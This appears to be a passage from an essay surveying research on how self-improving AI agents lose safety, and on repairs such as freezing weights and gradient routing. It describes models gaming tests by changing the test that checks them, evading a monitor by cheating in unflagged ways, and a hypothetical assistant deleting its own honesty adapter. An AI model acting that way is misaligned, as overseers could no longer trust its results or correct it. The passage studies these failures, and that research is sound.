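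A search program spent 20 rounds rearranging how an agent used its model on coding tasks. In the best arrangement, the model made three independent attempts, then combined them or chose among them. The agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the model refuses on each attempt 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, it refuses on all three only 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8%. So nearly the whole fall would be expected if the model always chose an answer over a refusal in the last step. Shao and colleagues did find that the model preferred more detailed answers at this step, and these were often the more harmful ones.

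### Comparing the two levels

Most of these experiments used different tests, but RedCode-Gen appears in three of them.

| What changed | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 31.3% | 0.6% | 30.7 | 98% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 32.5% | 5.0% | 27.5 | 85% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 99.4% | 54.4% | 45.0 | 45% |
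| Workflow | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 36.3% | 5.6% | 30.7 | 85% |

Memory caused the largest drop in percentage points but the smallest relative to the starting level. The models also differ in size, earlier safety training and amount of self-improvement, so the table can't show whether changes to the weights or to the scaffold do more harm. It does show that an agent can lose a large part of its caution through its notes or workflow alone, so freezing the weights is not enough to preserve that caution.

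*SEABench* (2026) also criticizes Shao and colleagues for comparing averages before and after without tracing particular failures to particular changes. For memory, *MemEvoBench* (2026) now offers some support from a more direct test, reporting that attacks on its agents succeeded much less often once the researchers removed the accumulated memory. A fair comparison of the levels would put one model through both kinds of change, with the same tasks and tests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) does half of this by holding each model fixed while its memory grows.

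Shao and colleagues' repairs all worked in part:

| Repair | Measure | Before self-improvement | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training for the 7-billion base model | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Telling the coding agent that its notes are for reference only | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Telling the workflow's last step to consider safety | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

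A warning to check for danger also raised the refusal of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0%.

Retraining recovered almost three quarters of a small loss, and the instruction about notes recovered little more than a quarter of a large one. But deleting the coding agent's notes would reverse its loss completely, because 99.4% is the same model's score without them. The equivalent for weights is restoring an older copy, which is easy if someone has kept one. SEAL stores each update as an *adapter*, a small set of numbers added to the original weights. An owner who keeps the adapter in a separate file can remove it. How easily she can reverse a change therefore depends partly on how she stores it, and less on the level at which it is made than Ren and colleagues' description suggests.

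Notes have a clearer advantage when the owner wants to remove one bad lesson and keep the rest. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save what they have learned as reusable skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved some unsafe skills, and 15 of the 21 went on to do harm in a new session. The paper's system, SafeEvolve, checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task calls for it. This cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% and left the agents almost as useful as before. Retrained weights can't be checked this way because they don't store lessons as separate items.

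### Looking for a part of the weights to freeze

If an agent's values occupied their own part of its weights, its owner could freeze that part and let the agent retrain the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

A training run moves a model's weights in some direction, in a space with one dimension for every weight. The researchers compared the main directions of a run that made a model safer, a run on mathematics problems and a run on harmful answers. When each run has a single main direction, the overlap between two runs is the square of the cosine of the angle between their directions. Suppose a model has three weights. One run changes only the first weight, in direction (1, 0, 0), and another moves in direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their overlap is 0.6² = 0.36.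 Two random directions in three dimensions have an average overlap of 1/3, so 0.36 is hardly more than chance.

Safety training and harmful training push the same behaviour in opposite ways, so they should overlap the most if safety has its own directions. The strongest overlap was instead between mathematics and harmful answers in ordinary aligned models, and between mathematics and safety in models with training aimed only at safety.

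In another experiment, closer to what an owner would want, the researchers trained models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. For the largest Qwen model, this raised accuracy in mathematics from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then tried to keep the mathematical gain without the added harmfulness by removing from each update the part that lay along the main directions of safety training, but this reduced mathematical skill as well as harmfulness.

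Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. They looked only at linear directions in fairly small models, so values could still be separable in some more complicated way.

Other evidence suggests that safety depends heavily on a small fraction of a model's weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which altering a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. The two findings are compatible, because altering certain weights can destroy safety even if protecting those weights is not enough to preserve it.

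Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tried freezing weights directly in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. After they trained a safety-tuned Llama model on a new task, attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded 53.84% of the time. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety reduced this to 33.95%, and freezing the top 50% reduced it to 18.43%. Their own method lowered it to 14.67% while freezing only 10%, because it first describes the weights in different coordinates.

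To see why coordinates matter, suppose a model has two weights and refuses harmful requests whenever their sum is large enough. Freezing the first weight does little to preserve refusal, because training can still change the sum through the second. But if you describe the model by the sum and the difference of the weights, you can freeze the sum and let training change the difference. Kim and colleagues find suitable coordinates by recording a model's internal activity on examples of refusal.

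The gain from new coordinates was smaller in another comparison. On a chat version of the model, freezing well-chosen ordinary weights reduced successful attacks from 20.78% to 9.17%, and the new coordinates reduced them to 6.90%, with slightly lower scores in mathematics. The main measure is also a narrow test of safety, because it counts an attack as successful if the answer does not open with a standard refusal. Still, the results show that a frozen part can be useful even if it isn't reserved for safety, since training for mathematics can often work by adjusting other weights.

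It is less clear how long such a freeze would last. Springer and colleagues argue that training can start in a direction that avoids the sensitive weights and still curve towards them. Under their assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training in that period does at least 16 times the damage. Their experiments support other parts of the theory but do not test this law. If they are right that the sensitive directions shift, coordinates chosen once will go out of date. Kim and colleagues fixed their coordinates at the start and trained on the new data three times. An assistant that retrained itself every month would need someone to find the coordinates repeatedly.

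### Training a trait into chosen weights

A designer can also choose in advance which weights should hold a trait. For each example, training computes a *gradient*, which determines how much to change each weight. For examples of a certain kind, *gradient routing* sets the gradient to zero everywhere except in the chosen weights, so only those weights learn from them.

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 units in each of a small model's first eight layers. Removing those units raised the model's error by 0.182 on a test of dangerous biology and by only 0.032 on ordinary text, even after the model had seen two virology examples again. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a refined version tolerated wrongly labelled data and resisted deliberate attempts to retrain the missing knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables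 Access Control* (2026) extended the approach to separate modules for several risky abilities, in models with up to 5 billion weights.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to behaviour. Their model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and submitting it with the test that would check it, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When the researchers penalised the cheating it caught, the model stopped cheating that way but cheated in a different way in about 26% of its answers.

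The researchers then added two adapters to the model. They trained only one on answers that the monitor flagged, and both on all other answers. With both in place, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the adapter trained on flagged answers, cheating almost disappeared. When the model had no chance to cheat, its solve rate on the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The monitor did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it.

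The method can also delete useful skills that ended up in the same adapter, and it fails if the cheating the monitor catches is too different from the cheating it misses. Ward and colleagues are not sure why it works as well as it does.

All these experiments isolate something that people want to remove, and removal succeeds because the rest of the model works without it. If the furniture seller's assistant had its honesty in a separate adapter, she could easily freeze it, but the assistant could just as easily delete it if it had access to the file, and its sales would not suffer. *NeST* (2026) comes closer to building a trait into the model by training refusal into selected neurons while freezing everything else. It records which neurons these are so that people can strengthen the same neurons in later versions, but the repair still depends on people.

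### Values that other abilities depend on

The opposite design would entrench a value by making other abilities depend on it. Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that values and skills are closely linked in language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned in areas unrelated to code. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of author who would write such code unasked.

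Springer and colleagues saw a similar spread in two small models. Training them on bad medical advice or risky financial advice made them about as harmful on unrelated requests as training them on openly harmful answers did. Ward and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may go on to deceive people and sabotage research.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, cites this kind of spread as a reason to train character more than rules. Its example is a rule that the model should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject. A model that learned to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. The constitution therefore relies mostly on judgement and explained values. It also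 includes a short list of absolute prohibitions and asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, in case training has instilled the wrong values.

If honesty shapes a model's whole approach to its job, it may carry over to situations that no rule mentions. The furniture seller's assistant might then keep honest accounts because it learned to give honest delivery dates. But if the assistant trains on emails that closed a sale, and some of those emails invented a shortage of oak tables, that dishonesty could spread to its accounts as well.

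Dependence can protect a value only if losing the value would also weaken some ability, and the model's evaluator would detect the change. In the evidence so far, models have lost values while their abilities improved. The 7-billion coding model from Absolute Zero lost nearly all its refusals while getting better at coding and mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues' models became better at mathematics and more harmful in the same training run. Bacteria with a locked genetic code die when they lose it, but these models kept working. Training a skill can change a model's values, and the skill does not seem to need the old values afterwards. Unless someone makes skills depend on values, the link between them puts the values at risk more than it protects them.

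It can make repair easier, though. In Ward and colleagues' experiments with very small models, the monitor caught only some kinds of cheating, but deleting the adapter suppressed the other kinds too. Related faults seem to be linked, so an owner who finds one may be able to remove several.

A model with good character might also protect that character by influencing what it learns next. In SEAL the model writes its own training data, and an honest assistant could leave out emails that claim false shortages. That would help only with data the assistant recognises as bad. Absolute Zero's puzzles were harmless, so an honest model would have had no reason to refuse them. If honesty weakens as refusal did, the furniture seller would need to test for it after every training run, including those that seem unrelated to honesty.
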